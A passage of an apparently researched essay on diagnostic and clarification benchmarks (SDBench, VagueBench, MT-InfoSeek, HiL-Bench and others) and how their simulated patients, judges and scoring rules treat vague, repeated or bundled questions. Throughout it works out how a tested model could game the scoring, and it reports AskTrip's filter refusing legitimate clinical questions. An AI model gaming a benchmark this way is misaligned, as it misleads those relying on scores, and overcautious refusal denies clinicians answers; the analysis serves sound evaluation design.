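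The June 2025 transcript suggests that the rule is looser, at least for opening questions. MAI-DxO first asked the patient to describe in her own words the main problems that had brought her in and when each began. The Gatekeeper replied with ten symptoms, from breathlessness to excessive thirst, and said how long several had lasted. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions before ordering its first test. The Gatekeeper answered all of them, and under the pricing rule they cost $300 in total.

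With one of the 15 questions, MAI-DxO also got test results for free. It asked whether the patient had had any scans in recent months and what they had found. The Gatekeeper gave the findings of two CT scans and an MRI, although its rules require it to withhold imaging until the model orders it. The reply is realistic, because a real doctor could also read earlier reports without paying for new scans. But a model that asks about old scans may get findings for free that another model pays for by ordering new ones.

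This is only one transcript, and Nori and colleagues do not report how much free questions contributed to scores. They did test whether it helps to put several requests in one message. MAI-DxO could normally ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at a time. On the 56 newest cases, a version limited to one request per message was just as accurate, at 83.9%, and cost $3,991 per case instead of $5,084. It probably saved money by ordering tests one at a time and stopping once it had an answer. Nori and colleagues describe no limit on the number of turns, so this version could still ask any number of questions.

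### How the Judge treats a vague diagnosis

A model could also try giving a final diagnosis so general that it is almost certain to be right. Under the Judge's five-point rubric, which physicians wrote, a diagnosis needs at least 4 points to count as correct.

| Score | Diagnosis | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the published diagnosis, or more specific | Yes |
| 4 | Right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Yes |
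| 3 | Right general category, with a major error in cause, site or specificity | No |
| 2 | Only superficial similarity, such as naming a symptom without its cause | No |
| 1 | Completely wrong | No |

An answer that names only the general category of disease therefore gets 3 points and counts as wrong. In the June 2025 case, "a disease of the histiocytes" would probably have scored 3. An answer also gets 3 points if it adds an unrelated disease to the correct one, so "Erdheim-Chester disease or lymphoma" would fail. The boundary between 3 and 4 depends on treatment. "Bacterial endocarditis", a heart infection, can count as correct even if the published diagnosis also names the bacterium, as long as the doctor would manage the patient in much the same way.

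Physicians checked the Judge by grading 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human participants. They disagreed with it on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. The Judge therefore seems to block this shortcut well. A model that has extracted the whole file with broad questions must still name one specific disease.

### The comparison with physicians

The physicians' 20% attracted the most criticism. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that bold claims of superiority rested on research that had not yet been peer reviewed. The 21 physicians were also all generalists, who would normally refer cases this difficult to a specialist. They could not use search engines or other online medical sources, partly because the published cases are online. Nori and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

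The free questions may also have favored the models. The physicians, who were told to finish as many cases as they could, asked an average of 6.6 questions per case and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Every extra question took time, which gave them a reason to stop that a language model doesn't have. MAI-DxO asked more than twice as many questions in the published transcript.

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a revised version of the study. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. Generalists diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. The ban on references had therefore made the gap look larger, though most of it remained. The main claim changed from four times as accurate to "more than twice" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can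 diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On a second set of cases, from patients admitted through US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases.

### Replications and successors

Outside researchers can now examine the Gatekeeper. *SDBench*, the project page for the revised version by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, links to the code, the prompts and five invented cases that anyone can use. The journal cases require a license. The Gatekeeper still invents missing results, and the Judge still requires a score of 4 or 5.

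In *GraphDx* (2026), a different team ran MAI-DxO on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3 to compare it with their own diagnostic system. They used their own simulated patient, test results and judge, so their experiment tests MAI-DxO but not SDBench's rules.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 still charge for tests but handle the hidden facts differently. Both use real emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US hospital records. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), the tested model investigates patients with chest pain. It can order only one test or examination at a time, each at a fixed price, so it cannot get several examinations for the price of one visit. Only the judge sees the diagnosis, so the model cannot extract it from the information source. The benchmark also reports how often a model misses a dangerous condition, which should discourage saving money by ordering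 too little.

The other benchmark, *Safe to Stop?* (2026), covers 1,834 patients with abdominal pain. When the record has no result for a test, the benchmark tells the model so and still charges it the full price. The model can therefore again learn which tests the real doctors did not order, which is the leak that led Nori and colleagues to invent results. But it has to pay for each such clue, and every result it receives is genuine. The model chooses from 12 groups of tests and measurements, so it cannot make vague requests. It also gets the history of the patient's illness at the start, so it has nothing to learn from interviewing the patient.

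## When a broad question is good practice

Medical teachers recommend starting with a vague question, which a refusal rule treats as a fault. Yorkshire and Humber Deanery's *Uses open questions appropriately*, guidance for trainee family doctors in England, approves of doctors who ask most of their open questions at the beginning and then move on to closed ones. It criticizes open questions "at random stages". A doctor who begins with "What can I do for you today?" is following this advice, and a real patient answers. If a simulated patient asks for something more specific instead, the test may penalize a model for starting the way good doctors do.

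This objection matters little at the start of an interview, because the State Aware Patient Simulator always answers the doctor's first message and SDBench's Gatekeeper answered a broad opening message. It matters more from the second turn on. "Please go on" has no specific focus, so Liao and colleagues' simulated patient should refuse it as ambiguous.

However, open questions are not always vague. An open question invites a free answer, while a closed one asks for a yes, a no or a choice between options. "What does the pain feel like?" is open but names a symptom, so a refusal rule allows it. A closed question can also be vague, such as "Is there anything else?"

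### What open and closed questions obtain

*Open-Ended Questions* (Takemura, Sakurai and colleagues, 2005) found that medical students who made better use of open questions also obtained more information. The study covered 1,220 students in Japan, who each had five minutes to interview an actor playing a patient. Medical school physicians judged how well they used open questions. The finding is only a correlation, and those students may have been better interviewers in other ways too.

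Recordings of real consultations show a similar pattern. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* covers 55 initial questions that clinicians asked in emergency departments. Patients typically gave minimal answers to the 46 closed questions. They gave longer replies to the nine open ones, often describing conflicting thoughts.

In *Opening clinical encounters in an adult musculoskeletal setting*, a study of 42 first visits to physiotherapists, patients spoke for an average of 15 seconds after a closed opening question, 23 seconds after an open one, and 47 seconds after one that was open but focused. These differences are uncertain because only seven visits began with a focused open question and the physiotherapists interrupted 60% of all the answers. Still, focused open questions drew the longest answers, and they are also the type most likely to satisfy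 a refusal rule.

The order of the questions seems to matter more than the number of open ones. Takemura, Atsumi and Tsuda (2007), in *Identifying Medical Interview Behaviors that Best Elicit Information from Patients*, analyzed videotaped visits by 315 outpatients. Three interviewer habits were associated with getting more information from patients: starting broadly and narrowing down gradually, encouraging the patient to continue, and summarizing what the patient had said. Narrowing down had the strongest association, even after the researchers adjusted for interview length. They also measured open questions, which were not among the three. These findings support asking one or two broad questions followed by specific ones, but not asking "Anything else?" every turn.

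Broad questions also miss a lot. The review *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but a typical opening question often brings out only one. Doctors also need closed questions to find symptoms that patients haven't noticed or consider unrelated. *Educational Impact of Generalist–Specialist Collaborative Outpatient Training for Medical Students* describes students learning that open questions fail to bring out these symptoms.

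A vague closed question may get no information. *Opening the "black box" of informed consent appointments for genome sequencing* reports that staff asked closed questions such as "Any questions?" 30 times, and people answered "No" 25 times. These people were deciding whether to have a genetic test rather than describing an illness, but their answers resemble the denials that a vague question may draw from the simulated patient in *DIPSY*.

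Patients also respond better to broad openings, a benefit that a count of facts doesn't capture. In a study of visits by 142 patients to 28 physicians, patients rated the physicians' listening and warmth higher after a general opening question than after a request for confirmation, such as "Sore throat, huh?" (Robinson and Heritage, 2006).

### Whether simulated patients answer too fully

Defenders of refusal rules can reply that these rules correct a flaw in the simulation. A real patient asked "Anything else?" may mention one more symptom or say no, while a language model with the whole case in its prompt may recite half of it. Refusing to answer is also unrealistic, but it distorts the score less.

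A long answer can be realistic. *The "difficult" patient*, a German article on examining patients with balance problems, reports that patients who can speak freely at the start finish after about a minute and a half on average, which is more than 200 words at 150 words a minute. The more important difference between real and simulated patients is probably what they talk about. Real patients include irrelevant details and leave out facts that seem unconnected, while a simulated patient usually works from a case summary that already contains the relevant facts.

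In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared simulated patients with human actors. Their benchmark, SPBench, contains 58 cases from two training manuals for actors who play patients. Each simulated patient answered the same series of doctor's questions, and GPT-4o rated its answers on eight criteria, including whether it revealed only what the doctor had asked for. On that criterion, a patient loses one point out of five for each piece of information it volunteers, so the scores out of 100 can be converted into roughly how many pieces it volunteered.

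| Patient | Disclosure score | Over-disclosures per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human actors | 98.5 | 7 |
| EasyMED | 98.2 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0 | 20 |
| Du and colleagues' patient | 94.6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.4 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 79 |

EasyMED is Zhang and colleagues' simulated patient. One model classifies the doctor's question under up to three topics, such as allergies or family history, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes the answer. Gemini over-disclosed about half as often in this system as it did alone.

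EasyMED also has a refusal rule, under the heading "Anti-cheating measures". If the doctor says "Summarize your medical history", the patient asks what the doctor means. But the instructions list "How was your health in the past?" as a question to answer, and the sample answer mentions a normal checkup the previous year. The two questions are about equally broad, so the rule seems to depend partly on whether the doctor sounds like they are reading from a form.

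The comparison only partly supports the reply. The human answers come from manuals for training actors to play patients, and these actors are supposed to reveal only what the doctor asks for. SPBench therefore compares the models with people who follow this rule, whereas untrained patients might volunteer much more.

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reply length varied widely between models. They took 21 interviews in which actors played patients with respiratory illnesses and put the doctors' exact words to ten models. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 36 to 41, and Mixtral 8x7B averaged 90. A designer could therefore avoid much of the talkativeness by choosing a different model, although a short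 reply can still contain several facts.

Oversharing may also be hard to notice, because a reply can sound natural while revealing more than a real patient would. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), people who tried to tell simulated patients' replies from human ones did worse than chance on the simulated replies.

Neither SPBench nor the word counts separate broad questions from specific ones. To test the reply directly, researchers would have to ask untrained and simulated patients the same broad questions and count the relevant facts in each answer.

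### Patients whose openness the designer sets

A designer can decide how forthcoming the patient should be instead of having it refuse vague questions. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency patients with 37 combinations of traits, such as distrust, poor memory or limited English. Most patients may reply with up to three sentences of at most 20 words each, and a verbose patient with up to eight, so a vague question can draw up to 60 words from most patients and 160 from a verbose one. Every patient is also instructed to reveal details gradually.

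Four clinicians held 108 conversations with these patients and rated the patients an average of 3.89 out of 4 on six criteria, including whether they communicated like real emergency patients. None of the criteria directly covered how much a patient revealed. The clinicians also knew which traits each patient was supposed to have.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measures how a patient's openness affects diagnostic accuracy. The simulated patient has 8 to 16 facts to share and gives only the main complaint in its first reply. Five models interviewed it in 85 cases, with a limit of 20 turns. Average accuracy was 79% with a cooperative patient, 76% with a reluctant one and 69% with one that deliberately withheld facts.

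Making the patient less open lowered the scores but barely changed the ranking of these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at every level of openness, and only the bottom two models swapped places. They were about one case apart when the patient withheld facts. However, Luo and colleagues did not include a model instructed to ask only vague questions, so the experiment does not show whether a reticent patient would stop such a model from scoring well.

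A reticent patient may discourage vague questions but make it more worthwhile to ask many specific ones. In one case, the withholding patient initially hid 9 of its 15 facts and revealed them only if the doctor asked directly, explained why they mattered and offered reassurance. When the patient was both withholding and domineering, coverage fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for the models that usually asked the most questions, and by 16 to 18 points for those that usually stopped early.

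### A short answer instead of a refusal

The patient in *DIPSY* begins with a single symptom, much as real patients often mention only one of their concerns, and experts judged its gradual disclosure clinically plausible. We can compare a limited answer with a refusal using the invented example from the first section (20 hidden facts, six turns, half a fact per specific question). Suppose the patient now gives two facts in reply to the first vague question and nothing new in reply to another.

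| Doctor's questions | 4 facts for every vague question | Refusal rule | 2 facts, once only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six vague | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Six specific | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One vague, then five specific | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Under the refusal rule, a doctor who starts broadly and narrows down gets fewer facts than a doctor who asks only specific questions. With the short answer, the doctor who narrows down does best and the one who asks only vague questions does worst, the ranking medical teachers would want. This ranking holds as long as the first answer contains more than half a fact but fewer than three facts.

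Unlike a refusal, a short answer also doesn't hint that the doctor should be more specific, but the limit on repeated questions is harder to enforce. The simulator has to recognize "What else is going on?" and "How have you been otherwise?" as the same request. If it treated six rewordings as six new questions, the vague doctor would get 12 facts. Some designers deliberately reward persistence. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* describes an earlier simulator, by Schlager and colleagues, that gradually reveals more in response to repeated and targeted questions. This may be realistic, but it makes repetition more useful.

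A short answer is therefore the better guard if software controls which facts reach the model that writes the reply. If that model has the whole record and only an instruction to withhold facts, a refusal is probably safer, because any fact in the reply would then clearly be a mistake.

### AskTrip and the two errors of a vagueness filter

Both approaches depend on recognizing vague questions, which can go wrong. In April 2026, Trip Database reviewed about fifty questions that AskTrip, its service for answering clinicians' medical questions, had refused to answer, many of them for being vague. It concluded that the service's filter was mainly catching "unpolished" questions rather than unsafe ones.

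Some of the rejected questions were only topics, such as "immunotherapy in TNBC" (triple-negative breast cancer). Others were very specific but badly typed. One clinician gave a patient's vitamin B12 level, named the drug that had lowered it and asked for the right dose of a supplement. Several Spanish questions failed because of missing accents, unusual phrasing or capital letters. In some cases, AskTrip rejected a question and then suggested almost the same one with the typing errors corrected, so it had evidently interpreted the original correctly.

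Trip Database proposed that AskTrip answer clear questions directly and reject only those with no recoverable clinical meaning, giving the real reason for the rejection. For messy questions in between, it would show its interpretation and then answer, so that the clinician could correct a misreading. The review covered only rejected questions, so it doesn't show how often the filter erred overall or how many bad questions it let through.

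A vagueness filter can accept a vague question or reject a specific one. If it rejects a specific question, a clinician using AskTrip goes without an answer, and a tested model loses a turn. In a benchmark, this second error could lower the scores of models that write tersely or in a language the filter handles badly.

A filter that accepts a vague question helps the model that asked it, but hurts the more skilled models that fall below that model in the ranking and anyone who relies on the score, such as a hospital choosing a model. In a service like AskTrip, the clinician may get an answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

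In a benchmark, wrongly accepting a vague question can do more damage than wrongly rejecting a specific one. Suppose a filter misjudges one question in ten of each kind, and the patient gives four facts whenever a vague question gets through. Over six turns, a doctor who asks only specific questions can expect 2.7 facts instead of 3. A doctor who asks only vague questions can expect 2.4 instead of none, which removes most of the difference between them. If the patient gave only one fact each time a vague question got through, that second doctor could expect 0.6. A designer who can't make the filter more accurate can therefore limit the damage by making the patient's answers shorter.

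## Releasing facts one at a time

Some designers split the hidden case into small facts, and the information source releases a fact only when the tested model asks about it. A vague question matches none of these facts, as with the simulated patient in *DIPSY*. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to everyday requests with VagueBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model asks for missing information before it answers.

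### How VagueBench hides facts

Zhang and colleagues started with over 100,000 requests sent to a commercial AI assistant and kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for a good answer. Language models then listed the facts in each request. Each fact is either an intent, meaning something the user wants done, or a detail, such as a budget or a format. The average request contains 1.36 intents and 4.63 details.

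A language model then wrote two less complete versions of each request. The intent-vague version hides what the user wants done but keeps every detail, which leaves 77% of the facts on average. The fully vague version is a short phrase that keeps only 19%. Because the designers chose what to remove, they know which facts the tested model has to recover.

In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto for a business meal, but the fully vague request, "Palo Alto Japanese food", leaves out five facts.

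| Hidden fact | What the model has to ask about |
|---|---|
| The user wants restaurant recommendations | What the user wants, the kind of help, or the goal |
| Near University Avenue | Location |
| Business meal | Occasion, company or purpose |
| About $120 per person | Budget or price |
| Private room preferred | Atmosphere, seating or private rooms |

### The simulated user's rules

The language model GLM-5.1 plays the user and follows five rules:

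- If a question matches a hidden fact, the user states the fact briefly. The match depends on meaning, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" counts as a question about the budget.
- If a question matches nothing, the user deflects it with a stock reply, such as "you decide for me".
- The user never volunteers a fact.
- The user releases each fact once. If the model asks again, the user repeats the answer or says "I mentioned that earlier", and the model gets no further credit.
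- If a question matches several facts, the user releases all of them in one reply.

The conversation ends when the model gives its answer, when it has recovered every fact, or after 10 turns. The information acquisition rate (IAR) measures how efficiently the model asked:

$$\text{IAR} = \frac{\text{hidden facts recovered}}{\text{turns spent asking}}$$

Suppose a model asks about the budget and then asks "Anything else?" twice. It has recovered one fact in three turns, a rate of 0.33. Asking about the budget three times gives the same rate. Vague and repeated questions add turns without adding facts, so they can only lower the rate.

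Some very general questions still work. "What would you like help with?" names no topic, but it would release the first fact in the table. In the intent-vague version, intents are the only hidden facts, and 69% of requests have just one. If the other requests accept equally general questions about the goal, a model could recover all the missing facts in most of these conversations by always opening with the same question. That question is often the right one to ask, but asking it shows only that the model noticed something was missing.

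As in *DIPSY*, the deflections can also mislead. A user who wants a private room may answer "Anything else?" with "I don't have particular preferences".

The simulated user also has the whole list of hidden facts in its instructions, so, like SDBench's Gatekeeper, it has to withhold facts it can see. It matches the question against the list and writes the reply in a single step. Zhang and colleagues checked the program that counts the released facts, and on 50 sampled turns it agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The check did not measure how often the simulated user reveals something nobody asked about.

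### Three questions in one message

A model that asks about the location, the occasion and the budget in one message recovers three facts in one turn, a rate of 3 facts per turn. Asking the same questions separately takes three turns and gives a rate of 1. Asking all five questions in one message would give a rate of 5.

Zhang and colleagues chose this rule so that a model would not look inefficient because the simulated user answered only part of its message. The rule is partly realistic, since a person asked "which city and what occasion?" will normally answer both parts. But the simulated user never skips the seventh question in a list or gives up on the conversation, as a real person might.

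Questions that reveal no facts also don't lower a model's rate if it asks them in the same message as one that does. Suppose a model opens every conversation by asking about the goal, location, budget, deadline, format, length, audience and tone. In the restaurant example, three of these eight questions match a fact, so the model gets a rate of 3, the same as if it had asked only those three. SDBench has the same weakness because it charges a flat fee for a visit. One of VagueBench's prompts tells the model to "Ask at most one question at a time", but the simulated user still answers bundled questions.

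Dividing by the number of questions instead of the number of turns would remove this advantage. The checklist would then score 3/8, while three well-chosen questions would score 1 whether or not the model bundled them. The grader would have to count the questions in each message, which is harder than counting turns. Ask-F1, a score for coding agents, also counts questions rather than turns.

### Whether the training cap stops bundling

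Zhang and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask better questions. Their reinforcement learning method, DialogGRPO, builds practice conversations in advance. At each point, another model that can see the hidden facts suggests several questions, and the simulated user answers each one. Training then strengthens the questions that earn more than the alternatives. A question that recovers at least one new fact earns

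$$\text{reward} = \alpha \min(n, \delta) + V$$

Here *n* is the number of new facts, *δ* is the cap, and *α* sets how much each fact counts. *V* is the average value of the conversation's possible continuations, where each continuation's value is the coverage score of its final answer minus a penalty *λ* for each further turn. A question that recovers nothing earns only the average value of the alternatives' continuations, minus one turn's penalty. Training therefore discourages vague and repeated questions.

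The cap is there to keep one very productive question from dominating the comparison. Zhang and colleagues do not give its value, but bundling earns more whatever the value is. Suppose three facts are missing and the final answer would have the same coverage, *F*, either way. A message that asks for all three earns *α* min(3, *δ*) + *F*. A message that asks for one earns *α* + *F* − 2*λ*, because the model needs two more turns. Bundling is therefore ahead by

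$$\alpha\,[\min(3,\delta) - 1] + 2\lambda$$

The advantage of bundling is 2*α* + 2*λ* with a cap of three or more, and still 2*λ* with a cap of one. The cap reduces the reward for bundling but cannot make bundling a disadvantage, because the penalty for extra turns always favors the longer message. The cap also applies only during training, not to the benchmark's own score, so another developer could train a model to bundle as much as possible.

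Zhang and colleagues seem to regard bundling as efficient rather than as a shortcut. When they removed the reward for new facts, the trained model's IAR fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on intent-vague requests and from 0.87 to 0.85 on fully vague ones. They attribute the drop to the model losing its incentive to "pack multiple information units into a single question".

Even so, the trained model probably rarely put several questions in one message. It recovered less than one fact per turn on average, and in a published conversation about buying stocks, it asked one question at a time. But that average could also come from a mixture of bundled questions and failed ones, and the paper does not report how many questions each message contained.

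### How often the models asked

The test set contains 250 requests, each in a complete, an intent-vague and a fully vague version. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on at most 11% of the vague requests, so they had little chance to exploit the way questions are scored.

The table compares ways of making Qwen3.5-27B ask more questions. Answer coverage is higher when the final answer addresses more of the request's facts and adds fewer unsupported assumptions.

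| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, complete request | Asked, fully vague | IAR, fully vague | Answer coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 42.8% | 47.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| UoT (extra computation to choose questions) | 56.4% | 62.4% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate the best practice conversations | 6.4% | 85.6% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
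| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 91.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

With the prompt, the model asked questions almost as often when no facts were missing as when nearly all of them were. After either kind of training, the model could tell these cases apart.

IAR means little for a model that rarely asks questions, because it averages only the conversations in which the model asked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's IAR of 0.80 on fully vague requests equals the imitation-trained model's, but it is based on about nine conversations.

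Better questions also account for only part of the improvement in the answers. DialogGRPO raised answer coverage from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model had nothing to find out and rarely asked questions. Coverage rose by about the same amount on intent-vague requests, from 0.49 to 0.64, so that gain could come entirely from better answering. The larger gain on fully vague requests, from 0.38 to 0.67, is stronger evidence that the questions helped.

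GLM-5.1 both suggested the training questions and simulated the user in the test, so the trained model may have learned to phrase questions in a way that suits GLM-5.1. But the model also asked for clarification more often on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, where its rate rose from 1% to 16% after training. Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound, because real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

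### Limiting facts, question types or questions

*The Dialogue That Heals* limits how many facts each reply can contain. Its benchmark, MAQuE, has roughly 3,000 simulated patients, although the published breakdown by source adds up to 2,824. It divides each patient's case into about 24 facts on average. For example, "A white man of 22 years old with a painful, recurrent rash" becomes six facts. When the doctor asks a question, a language model selects up to three facts that answer it. A separate step then writes the reply from those facts and the conversation so far, much as in the State Aware Patient Simulator.

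In *The Dialogue That Heals*, with GPT-4o-Mini as the doctor, this control lowered coverage from 51% to 44% and diagnostic accuracy from 57.6% to 56.8%. The patient had been revealing more than the control allows, but the extra facts made little difference to diagnostic accuracy.

Limiting the number of facts released per round does not stop a model from asking a checklist of questions. If only one in ten questions reveals a fact, as in the invented example from the first section, a model can ask ten in each message and rarely reach MAQuE's limit of three. The limit is also generous for a model whose questions succeed, since ten rounds with three facts each would be enough to reveal all the facts in an average case.

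MAQuE therefore tells the doctor to ask one question per turn. Listing several unrelated questions lowers a separate score for following instructions, and repeating itself lowers another, but the doctor keeps the facts it obtained in both cases.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic simulator, rather than a language model, to decide what the patient reveals. The simulator matches each question to the closest of 100 question types derived from 35,792 real online consultations. It then looks up the corresponding facts and inserts them into a ready-made reply. Questions that fit no type get a fixed deflection. The same question about a given case therefore always gets the same facts.

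It also makes bundling questions less useful. The simulator assigns each message to one type, so a doctor who asks about fever, medication and allergies together should learn about only one of them. A broad question could still succeed if real doctors asked it often enough to become one of the 100 types.

MedConsultBench's completeness score multiplies the share of essential facts the doctor obtained by a bonus for finishing in fewer turns. A separate measure penalizes the doctor for collecting nonessential facts. It counts only facts the patient reveals, so a question that elicits no facts uses a turn but does not add to this penalty.

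The strictest limit is a single question. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, give a model a dataset and ask it to build a program that makes predictions. In 51 tasks, they hide which column the program should predict, and in 61 others, how they will score the predictions. In one of the column tasks, about bike rentals, they rename the right column "val_1", add a plausible decoy named "val_2", and tell the model to "predict value".

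Before building anything, the model can ask one question of fewer than 50 words. Claude Haiku 4.6 answers it literally and names the right column only if the model explicitly asks which one to predict. Haiku gives a fixed refusal to requests for anything else, such as modeling advice. With only one question, the model cannot ask again if its question was too vague. Asking for several facts at once helps little in the column tasks, because only one fact is missing.

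One question was often enough. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 on the original column tasks, 0.32 when the column was hidden, and 0.52 when the column was hidden but it could ask one question. Models had more trouble deciding whether to ask. When the prompt encouraged questions, they often asked about tasks that were already clear, and most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions on the column tasks were about style. When the prompt discouraged questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5% of the tasks with a hidden scoring method. Allowing only one question also understates what a model could learn from a longer conversation, as Stoisser and colleagues acknowledge.

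### Cooperative and uncooperative answers

Sources that release one fact per question can still differ in how helpful they are. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems from logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic, mathematics and biology problems, the model cannot ask a vague question because it has to name a particular unknown, such as whether a gene is active. A program then supplies the value.

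Often more than one reply to a question is consistent with the right answer, and the program has to choose one. Suppose Alice is elegant exactly when she is both busy and calm, and the right answer is that she is not elegant. The model asks whether she is busy. A cooperative oracle says no, which is enough to show that she is not elegant. An adversarial oracle says yes, so the model also has to ask whether she is calm. A random oracle picks a reply that fits the rules, or sometimes says "not sure".

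Huang and colleagues call the cooperative oracle "strictly easier", but they show the gap in a chart without giving a number. A related comparison gives some idea of its size. They gave four models problems about gene networks and measured how often each model obtained enough information to determine the answer. As the number of missing facts rose from one to four, this rate fell by 25 to 39 percentage points with the cooperative oracle and by 30 to 42 with the random one. Pooling the main results for the same four models gives a fall of about 41 to 47 points with the adversarial oracle. These figures show how quickly performance declined with each oracle, not the difference between their scores.

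MT-InfoSeek also shows when bundling questions can hurt performance. With the same total number of questions, models often did better on the logic and gene problems when they spread the questions over several turns, because each answer could guide the next question. VagueBench's facts are mostly independent, so a model loses little by asking about several at once. For example, knowing the budget for a meal does not change whether the model should ask about the location. But banning bundling can also hurt performance. On some of the mathematics problems, models limited to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

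Matching is less reliable in MT-InfoSeek's medical problems, where a language model decides which fact a question refers to. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the model's replies and found clear mismatches in 7%. The most common error was to accept a question that was related to a fact but did not ask about it. In one case, the model treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about how long it had lasted.

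A model can also still ask about everything in many of the gene problems, because they have no more than ten unknowns it can ask about and it has ten turns. Huang and colleagues left a random questioner out of their comparison for these problems because it would have obtained the necessary facts almost every time. The language models did much worse. When four facts were missing and the task was to predict the final state of one gene, GPT-5-mini asked just over two questions on average and obtained enough information in only 34% of cases.

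## Charging a coding agent for every wasted question

VagueBench counts turns, so it doesn't penalize useless questions in an otherwise useful message. HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, counts questions instead. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks for coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run commands. Each task lacks details that the tested model can get only by asking a simulated colleague, and every question that fails to get one of these details lowers one of the model's scores.

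### Gaps that a model cannot guess

Half of the tasks ask for a code change in a real software project, and half ask for a database query. Trinh and colleagues took the original tasks from two older benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, and chose ones that leading models usually solved. Annotators then gave each task three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers. Missing information accounts for 42% of the 1,131 blockers. For example, one database question mentions "quick pit stops" without defining how quick a stop must be. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and other guidance denies it.

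A model that could guess the details would not need to ask, so the annotators had to choose details with too many possible values to guess. A precise timeout in milliseconds qualifies, but port 8080 does not, because programmers use it by default. The answer must not appear anywhere the model can look, and the answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another.

Trinh and colleagues then checked that each task was feasible with the answers and very hard without them. Models that had no way to ask questions had to fail at least 95% of the time. When models had all the answers from the start, at least one had to succeed nearly 90% of the time.

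Many blockers become apparent only once the model starts working. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and let it ask questions, but didn't give it access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. A model that starts with a stock list of questions would therefore probably find few blockers.

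### Two possible replies

The model asks questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges each question by comparing it with a description of each blocker and some sample questions. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns the fixed text "irrelevant question". The judge never writes its own replies, so it cannot reveal anything beyond the answer to one blocker.

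The judge should reject a question that addresses the general topic without identifying a specific gap. If a question bundles several blockers, the tool answers only the one it targets most directly. A vague or bundled question therefore gets no more information than a specific one would. But as in *DIPSY*, the reply to a vague question can mislead. A model that words a good question too broadly may conclude that there is no gap and continue with a wrong assumption.

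On human-labeled questions, 97% of those the judge accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. Wrong rejections were therefore about three times as common as wrong acceptances, although Trinh and colleagues consider wrong rejections more harmful. If rejections are independent, a model that asks one good question about each of five blockers has only a 62% chance of getting all five answers at the first attempt. The model can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still counts against it. When the judge rejected more than a fifth of a task's valid questions, Trinh and colleagues added sample questions until it accepted over 85%.

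### What a wasted question costs

The benchmark reports how many tasks a model completes and, separately, how well it asks. The second score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{all blockers}}$$

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

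Recall is the share of blockers that the model resolves. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Trinh and colleagues chose it to deter question spam, which means asking many questions in the hope that some succeed. In their example, a model asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the model's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

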